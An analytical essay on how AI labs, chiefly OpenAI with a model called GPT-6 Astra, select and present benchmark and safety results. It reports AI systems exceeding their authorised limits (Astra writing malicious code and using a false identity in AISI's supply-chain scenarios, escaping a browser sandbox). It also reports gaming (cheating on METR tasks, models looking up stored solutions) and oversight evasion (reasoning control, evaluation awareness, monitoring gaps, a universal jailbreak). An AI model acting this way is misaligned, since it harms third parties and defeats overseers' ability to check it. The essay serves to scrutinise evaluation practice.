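Set-up also affects scores on tests that look more like ordinary work, such as SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real bug reports from software projects and checks whether its repairs work. The harness determines how the model searches the code, edits files and runs its own checks. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved scores by up to 11 to 15 percentage points, or 55 to 75 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

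Differences between rival labs are often smaller than that. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, six models from three labs score between 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE, another coding test. If the harness affects DeepSWE as much as it affects SWE-bench Verified, changing it could put any of the six first. In the same table, Astra scores 64.5% on the FrontierCode test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 64.9%. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an extra instruction, similar to one in Codex, to avoid unnecessary test files, among other things. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the test, but with a gap of 0.4 points even a small effect could decide the order.

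METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied much more, depending on the scoring rule. These estimates, called time horizons, give the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for Sol. In working time, they range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks.

The score depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting these attempts as failures gives the lowest estimate, but may underrate a model that could have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the highest estimate, but credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out could also overrate the model if it cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

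Shortcuts had already changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of two, but for Sol the highest estimate is roughly 24 times the lowest. METR published all three Sol estimates together, so anyone who read about the 270 hours in its report could also see the estimate of 11.3 hours.

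## Which results reach the public, and which do not?

A lab can leave unflattering figures, like those METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its launch post. Economists have a well-known argument that this should not help the lab, because buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller withholds. That argument depends on several conditions, most of which do not hold for AI benchmarks.

### Why hiding a bad score should not work

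The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers' suspicion of silence can push sellers to disclose even poor results. Suppose ten labs have taken the same test and scored 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and each can withhold its score but not lie about it. If nobody published, buyers would expect the average, 55%, from every lab, so the five labs with 60% or more would gain by publishing. The remaining five average 30%, so the labs with 40% and 50% would publish too. The average would then fall to 20%, so the lab with 30% would publish, followed by the one with 20%. Only the lab with 10% would stay silent, and buyers could infer its score.

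Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if buyers know that every lab took the test, trust the published scores and are suspicious when a score is missing. Publishing also has to be cheap, and everyone has to agree on which result is better.

Buyers of AI models usually don't know which tests a lab ran. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this alone can stop the unravelling. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that buyers put the chance that Northmoor ran a certain test at *p*. If Northmoor publishes nothing, it may simply have nothing to publish, so buyers won't treat it as if it had scored zero. Northmoor then does best to hide any score below

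*t* = 100% × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

Northmoor gains nothing by publishing a score of exactly *t*, because buyers already expect that score from a silent lab. It hides scores below about 41% if *p* is 0.5, and still hides those below 24% if *p* is 0.9. The threshold falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted, only when buyers are certain that Northmoor took the test.

For most benchmarks *p* is low, because there are far more benchmarks than a lab can publicize. Branford and Kraft cite a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) that covered 445 benchmarks for language models alone. More than half of these relied on a disputed definition of the ability they tested, or on none, so people also disagree about what a good score would mean. A launch post has room for perhaps 40 results. Since every lab leaves out most tests, a buyer can infer very little from any one omission.

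A lab can mislead readers by publishing only its best results, even if every score is accurate. Suppose Northmoor and two rivals are equally good, and all three have scores on the same 40 tests. By chance, Northmoor will come first on about 13. If its launch post includes only those 13, it will appear to beat both rivals at everything. Each rival could do the same with its own 13 or so.

Labs can also leave out a whole subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that developers' own reports contained little on social effects, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. If no lab reports on a subject, the omission doesn't help a buyer choose between them, even if it looks suspicious.

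The argument still has some force for the most famous benchmarks, because customers and journalists notice when a lab stops reporting one. That is probably part of why OpenAI published long explanations when it gave up on two popular coding tests in 2026.

### What OpenAI put in Astra's table

OpenAI ended its launch post for GPT-6 Astra with a table of 40 results. The table compared Astra with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 13 rows, no rival had a score. Of the other 27, Astra came first in 21, tied for first in one and trailed at least one Claude model in five.

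OpenAI's post included some benchmarks on which Astra did worse than other models. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also came fourth out of six on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. But these results were in a long table at the end of the post, and the opening paragraph mentioned only scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%.

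OpenAI's table left some of the most useful comparisons blank. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, had a score in only 17 of the 40 rows. Anthropic had released it two days earlier, so OpenAI may have had no figures to print. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, the table gave Astra 67.0 and the best rival listed 68.1, with a blank for Fable 5.1. TNW reported that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. Meta had no column, though its Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of Astra on the Intelligence Index on launch day.

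OpenAI explained some blanks, saying it left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. Outside testers have also struggled with refusals. According to the news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 hands some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counts the older model's answers towards Fable's score. Vals AI publishes one score that includes them and another that counts every refusal as a failure. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. OpenAI's table listed Fable 5 at 48.7% on that test, without a note on how refusals counted.

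OpenAI also had to choose the settings for its rivals' models, and it did not do so consistently. On BenchCAD, a test of rebuilding three-dimensional objects, it printed Claude scores from a version of the test that Anthropic had modified. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it rejected Anthropic's modifications and used the official settings. On HealthBench Professional, it ran the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, it ran its own models without the usual six-hour limit, though it said that this made little difference. OpenAI disclosed these choices in footnotes, and each may be defensible, but a reader of the table alone would not know how many there were.

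Even the ranking of OpenAI's own models can depend on who runs the test. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and got 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. DeepSWE had 113 tasks when it first appeared, so each task was worth nearly a percentage point, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

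### The missing GDPval score

OpenAI's table had no row for GDPval, its own test of tasks from paid work. The omission is odd because only months before, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended GDPval's approach, in which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results.

Artificial Analysis has its own version, GDPval-AA v2, which covers 44 occupations. On 9 September it reported that Astra had scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol. If its scale works like Arena's, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. TNW's account of the launch-day results implies a drop of around 80 points. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Anthropic's best models. Astra may have stopped too early on work that rewards thoroughness.

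OpenAI may have run GDPval on Astra, seen a similar drop and left it out. It may also have skipped the test because human grading is slow and expensive, or because it preferred the newer workplace tests in its table. An outsider can't tell from the launch post which explanation is right, which is the situation Dye described. Artificial Analysis could run the test itself because OpenAI had made the dataset available, but if the test had been private, the public would not have learned the result.

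On launch day Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, which suggested that the new model was no better overall. The next day Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private questions. By 9 September Astra stood at 53, tied for first with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol. The two versions have different scales, so the lower number does not mean that Astra got worse. Artificial Analysis must have begun work on the new version before Astra's launch, and harder questions are a normal response when the leading models have similar scores. But for about a day, OpenAI's most important model looked like a disappointment on a respected index.

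### Endorsements, embargoes and headlines

In its post, OpenAI quoted employees of the two organisations behind FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described Astra's arrival as "end of one era, start of another". Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, called it "the best model we've ever tested" and said it had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3.

Kamradt's statement matches ARC Prize's data, but the human-parity result came from runs in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning. His quotation did not include the 62.7% result from the Standard harness. Readers could find that figure only on ARC Prize's website, along with the statement that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". At OpenAI's news conference the same day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which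 AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Kamradt's praise therefore helped promote a model about which OpenAI was making a claim that ARC Prize had declined to endorse.

There is no sign that OpenAI paid for either quotation. ARC Prize also published its lower score on launch day, when it could have waited a week to please OpenAI. But a lab chooses which sentences to print, so an accurate statement can reach millions of people without its qualifications. Evaluators could ask labs to print both scores next to any quotation.

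The post also quoted customers. Cognition, which makes a coding assistant, and the trading firm Jane Street praised Astra's results on their own internal tests. Outsiders cannot inspect these tests, and the companies quoted are unlikely to be a fair sample of those that tried the model.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave reporters a draft of the post under embargo, so they could not publish until an agreed time. An embargo lets reporters write more carefully, but while it lasts they have to rely mainly on the lab's own figures. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, found that the draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave it 99.9%. OpenAI told her that such adjustments to a draft were normal. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI says in the post that it reports each model's best score at any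 effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one run with a better one. The gain was tiny, but picking the best of six settings adds some luck to a score, as picking the best of several private entries does on Arena.

TNW later acknowledged that its launch story had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, and that a follow-up article had described human parity on the same basis. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score, but the published comparison made it look nearly thirteen times as high. Reporters could have avoided the mistake, since Buntz put the 62.7% in his headline on launch day.

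Sceptical reports can be selective too. In an article published after OpenAI decided in late September to shelve its next model, Live Science wrote that Astra's score on the Intelligence Index had remained "completely flat". Artificial Analysis had by then been showing a six-point gain for weeks. The article also said that OpenAI's data put Astra 10% to 20% ahead of its top competitors, though OpenAI's table showed a Claude model ahead on five tests.

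### The figures that changed after publication

OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, then withdrew it and put it back up later that afternoon. It gave Forlini several explanations for the withdrawal: a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally a reason that it could not disclose but that had nothing to do with the benchmarks. The archived copies that revealed the changes to the FrontierMath scores also showed changes on four other tests. Some of the results changed again over the next two days:

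| Result | First copy, 3 September | Later copies, 3 and 4 September | Copy of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
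| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The only lasting changes were a gain of 0.2 points for Astra and gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points for two of Anthropic's models. This does not fit well with a plan to inflate Astra's results. But the versions most favourable to Astra were online on the evening of the launch, when the post probably got most of its attention. During those hours, Astra appeared to hallucinate, or make things up, 4.7 times less often than Sol, compared with 2.9 times in the earlier and later figures.

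OpenAI's explanation, that it was correcting the figures to its best estimate of "available model performance", does not fit the change to Sol's ExploitBench score. OpenAI itself said that the new figure of 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers could not buy, and that it might go back to 5.5%. By 5 September it had done so, but it added a footnote calling the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face, and saying that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI's points about the reasoning level and the turn limit may both be partly true, but the first suggests that customers should use the 5.5% figure and the second suggests 11.5%.

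Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They had no direct evidence of it, and a lab doing this would have had little reason to restore the original figures. Their stronger complaint was that OpenAI's system card gave little detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions, so outsiders could not judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% was noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until just before a launch, but that labs should report what changed when they revise a score.

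### When a lab retires a test

A lab can also end an unwelcome comparison by persuading people to stop using the benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI called for two coding benchmarks to be retired, at times when Anthropic probably had the best published scores on them.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three people checking each, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Often a test required a detail that the instructions didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so a repair that worked would still fail.

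That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement. OpenAI did not name the leading model, but Anthropic had announced a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. Because these findings also reflect badly on OpenAI's own models, the company is unlikely to have published them only to discredit its rivals.

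OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, also sells evaluation services to the labs, according to VentureBeat. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Sources, Three Different SWE-Bench Pro Leaders* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, though other rankings had other leaders.

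OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated check flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents built on Codex then reviewed these 286, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Human engineers, five for each task, classed 249 as broken. The other 445 tasks received only the automated check, so the true number may be higher. The audit came out as OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

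OpenAI had a clear interest in this conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (73) and one point behind Claude Code with Fable 5.

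But outsiders had found serious problems before OpenAI published its audit. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history. In May, the startup Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks. By its count, the benchmark's graders failed a correct solution in 24% of cases and passed a bad one in 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the stored solution in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed, which accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never looked it up. Retiring SWE-Bench Pro therefore helped OpenAI partly by removing an unearned advantage for Claude.

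Datacurve has an interest in these findings because it has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, which it announced with them. GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE with 70%, and Opus 4.7 scored 54%. Datacurve also used an AI model to judge the solutions, but it published its tasks, test software and records of every run, so others can check the work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" and refers to Epoch's own review.

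The flaws in both benchmarks were real, but a lab can bias the public record by reporting flaws selectively. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so an audit of almost any large benchmark is likely to find some. If a lab audits only the tests on which it trails, its criticisms may all be correct, but the tests that remain will tend to suit its models. OpenAI's February audit was also biased because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. It could find correct solutions that the graders had rejected but would mostly miss wrong ones that they had accepted, whereas Datacurve's random sample could reveal both.

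The replacement benchmarks do not last long either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current version of the index contains neither SWE-Bench Pro nor DeepSWE. Each change may improve the index, but it also makes a new model's score harder to compare with last year's. A lab can also quote whichever version suits it until readers notice that a newer one exists.

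## Are safety results publicised differently?

When a model does badly on a coding benchmark, its maker can leave the score out of its publicity and sell the model anyway. A bad safety result can have much worse consequences, because the lab may have to delay the model, restrict it or explain itself to a government. But some alarming results also make a model look powerful, so a lab may have reasons to publicise them as well as to hide them.

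### What a lab can gain or lose

Labs can use good safety scores in their publicity much as they use other good scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it called it its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend, and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with more confidence. That claim appeals to companies that let AI send emails or spend money. But outsiders contributed little to the supporting evidence. The alignment section of OpenAI's launch table had six rows, and at least five were for tests that OpenAI had built. Only one row included a rival's model.

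A result showing that a model could do harm is harder for a lab to present, because the same skill can be both a selling point and a reason to restrict the product. OpenAI put Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, in the post's opening paragraph, beside its mathematics and puzzle scores. Further down, it said Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing dangerous abilities, and that the version on sale would refuse advanced hacking requests. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol can also be read as a measure of usefulness or risk.

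A safety failure is harder to advertise, and it can stop a release. OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after finding that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the site's related coverage.

Labs also get credit just for letting outsiders test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with various external testers. A lab can therefore benefit from outside testing even if the findings are mixed.

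### Are frightening results a form of marketing?

In spring 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from the general public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on a podcast that "fear-based marketing" might be the most effective way for a company to justify keeping AI to itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes him comparing the approach to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Altman was talking about a competitor, but OpenAI has since raised the same question about itself. Alongside Astra, it announced $1 billion in subsidies to give network defenders access through its Daybreak programme. The subsidies pay for protection against abilities that OpenAI was advertising the same day, although it was giving that protection away rather than selling it.

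OpenAI's own findings were also more alarming than those of one of its outside evaluators. OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in a web browser, supervised by human experts who were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI reported that the model broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the first success took 29 hours, on a copy of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

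The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase in ability and thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. Irregular's results don't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI's test let Astra run up to 64 subordinate agents and used different targets. But a lab that only wanted to reassure people would have emphasised Irregular's result.

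The best argument against the marketing explanation is that the warnings have hurt the labs that issued them. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, and it now monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes a lot of computing. Customers can't get the advanced hacking skills just by paying for them. A lab that exaggerated a danger for publicity would be taking on these burdens needlessly. Admissions of failure also give opponents evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

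Restrictions don't settle the matter, since they can make a product seem exclusive, and a lab may accept them mainly to avoid liability. It is more useful to check whether people with less to gain find the same abilities. On 1 December 2026 AISI, the UK government's evaluator, reported that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built without any deliberate weakness. AISI had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

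AISI has no model to sell, so its result is good evidence that the hacking ability is real. The press coverage still made the model look more impressive than AISI's data did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run in its headline, though the article also gives the median of about 15 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. No human defenders were watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. But AISI thought better software, a bigger budget or human help could improve the models' performance.

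Labs probably use alarming results to advertise, and the position of the ExploitBench score suggests that OpenAI did. This is a reason to distrust the emphasis in a launch post more than the finding itself.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A reassuring safety score can also mislead if it really measures general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues called this problem "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of the same name. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one score, then checked across many models how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. A more capable model knows more facts, so it will usually do better on such a test even if its maker has done nothing to make it safer.

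Suppose that, across the industry, each 10-point rise in a capability index has come with a 6-point rise on a certain safety test. Northmoor 3 gains 10 points on the index and 7 on the safety test. Northmoor's launch post could announce a 7-point improvement in safety, but a typical model with the same capability gain would have gained 6 of those points. Only the remaining point would suggest that Northmoor had done something more to improve safety, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

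A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores closely track general ability. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous wrong answers, its users are safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues objected to labs presenting such gains as separate progress on safety, and to researchers working on problems that would largely disappear as models grew.

Even in 2024, not every safety measure improved with ability. More capable models knew more about making weapons, for example. The models in that study are now old and the pattern may have changed, but Astra also did worse than Sol on some safety measures. OpenAI's staff check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. In one group of tests, Astra controlled the form of its reasoning on request 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for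 Sol. That ability would help a model hide its intentions.

OpenAI published this unwelcome result on launch day, in the overview, the system card and the launch post. A lab that published only safety scores that improve as models become more capable would have left it out.

### Two tests of whether Astra stays within its limits

Near the top of the launch post, OpenAI said it had built a new test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. On 28 September AISI published a test of a similar question, in which Astra did much worse than Sol.

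OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, in which a model proves that it has broken into a target by finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in nearby systems that were easier to break into than the real target, but that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked these decoys, called honeypots, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts.

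*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test. The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each, the model under test had to break into a particular machine. It received a list of the networks it could attack and a summary of many hours of failed attempts, and it found that it could apparently reach the internet. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of its actions, so nobody was harmed.

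In some runs, Astra noticed that the target used software from a public open-source project. It then wrote malicious code for the project, created a false identity and tried to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept the code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software that the target trusts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the exact rates:

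| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Attacking decoy systems near the target | Trying to put malicious code into an outside project |
| What the model starts with | A very hard or impossible problem | A summary of long, failed attempts at a hard problem |
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |
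| GPT-5.5 | Not in the launch table | 0%, from fewer scenarios |

Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own machinery alone without learning that a stranger's software project is also off limits. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of the decoy test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training seems to have carried over to the decoys and much less to AISI's scenarios. Customers therefore can't rely on either percentage alone to judge whether Astra will stay within its instructions.

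Each result also has weaknesses. AISI selected ten of its scenarios because they had often provoked Astra in early tests, and Astra made the most serious kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs on them. If those runs are part of the 29.2%, the rate on the other 90 scenarios was still about 27%, so the selection raised the overall rate only slightly. AISI thinks its figures may be too low, because some runs ended while Astra was still struggling to open a false account.

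Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes used this as a reason to attack. This would be less worrying if it had attacked only targets it correctly identified as fake, but it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. In one case it decided that a file's digital fingerprint was fake because it thought the fingerprint had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64.

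AISI had already reported results from an earlier version of the test in OpenAI's system card, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate rose to 29.2%. If Astra had attacked mainly because it recognised the simulation, the rate should have fallen. The two versions may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Suspicion could also have affected OpenAI's result, in the opposite direction. OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about whether the decoy test's problems were deliberately impossible. A model that thinks its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception over three days, saw it express awareness of being tested in up to 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way.

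On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of such limits. The card now says that a zero rate on the decoys does not show that Astra will respect every boundary, and that the test gives limited evidence about other tasks. These qualifications are fair, but people who read only the launch post saw "0% of cases" without them.

### Which result travelled further?

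OpenAI's result was more prominent than AISI's. It was in the introduction to a post that reporters had received in advance, while AISI's first result was in section 8.8 of the system card. AISI's full report came out 25 days after the launch. Fewer people probably saw AISI's figure in the week of the launch, though neither organisation has published numbers that would confirm this.

OpenAI disclosed the finding by publishing AISI's summary the day it released the model. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, found the 12% in the system card and pointed out that the launch announcement presented the model as well behaved but left out independent evidence to the contrary. After AISI's full report, the story also spread abroad. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news article, links the result to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra but gives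 no evidence that one caused the other.

Alarming results can also lose their qualifications as they spread. Help Net Security's headline says that Astra attacked "despite being told not to". In the runs behind the 29.2%, the instructions listed the permitted networks, which didn't include the internet, but didn't say that everything else was forbidden. When AISI added a sentence saying so, attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Four is still too many for a customer with valuable systems, but the finding that one clear sentence could prevent most of these attacks is more useful to customers than the headline.

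AISI had its own reasons to design the test this way. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during one of its hacking evaluations in July, AI agents with live internet access acted against real people and organisations without permission. OpenAI commented that only two of the 19 events involved its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the others came from another lab's models. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in the incident. OpenAI's comment was accurate and relevant, and it also shows that labs can compare themselves with rivals on safety failures, as they do on coding scores.

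### What Arena's conduct ranking can show

Arena's preliminary alignment ranking of October 2026, which OpenAI's models led, draws on about 90,000 sessions, enough to measure common faults well. If 30 models had shared the sessions equally, each would have had 3,000. For a model that made false claims in 5% of its sessions, the margin of error would then be less than one percentage point either way. Arena could reliably distinguish it from a model that made them in 8%, provided that both faced similar tasks and Arena judged the sessions correctly.

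Rare and serious misconduct is much harder to measure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff with both Astra and Sol, and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It found 34 with Astra and 73 with Sol. At those rates, 3,000 sessions would contain about two cases for Astra and four for Sol, so chance could easily put Astra's count above Sol's.

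OpenAI's models may well behave best in ordinary sessions and still attack strangers' software when a task seems impossible. Arena's visitors are unlikely to recreate AISI's conditions, which included many hours of failure and an unexpected route to the internet. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### When the lab decides what outsiders can check

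A lab can publish an outside tester's finding in full and still prevent the tester from checking the fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop users from getting help with hacking. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards for any request. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own external testers confirmed that the final set-up blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not check the final set-up itself.

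The safeguards may have been good by then, but Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The model could carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. A lab has a commercial reason to release soon after a repair, but an evaluator needs time to test it. In this case, the public had an independent finding that the safeguards had failed and OpenAI's claim that the repair had worked. Independent confirmation of the repair would have to wait until after the product's release.

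METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had much better access to OpenAI in summer 2026, but less freedom to publish. Each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and somebody accompanied them on site. Reuters described the pilot in a report carried by CNA.

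The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being checked. They also found a way for Codex agents to escape restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes.

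OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the visit ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy was necessary, because a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. But readers could not tell whether the omitted material contained technical details or embarrassing conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

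### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for the first phase with four organisations, which it called embedded assessors. It presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the labs and the American government.

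thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the main terms. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

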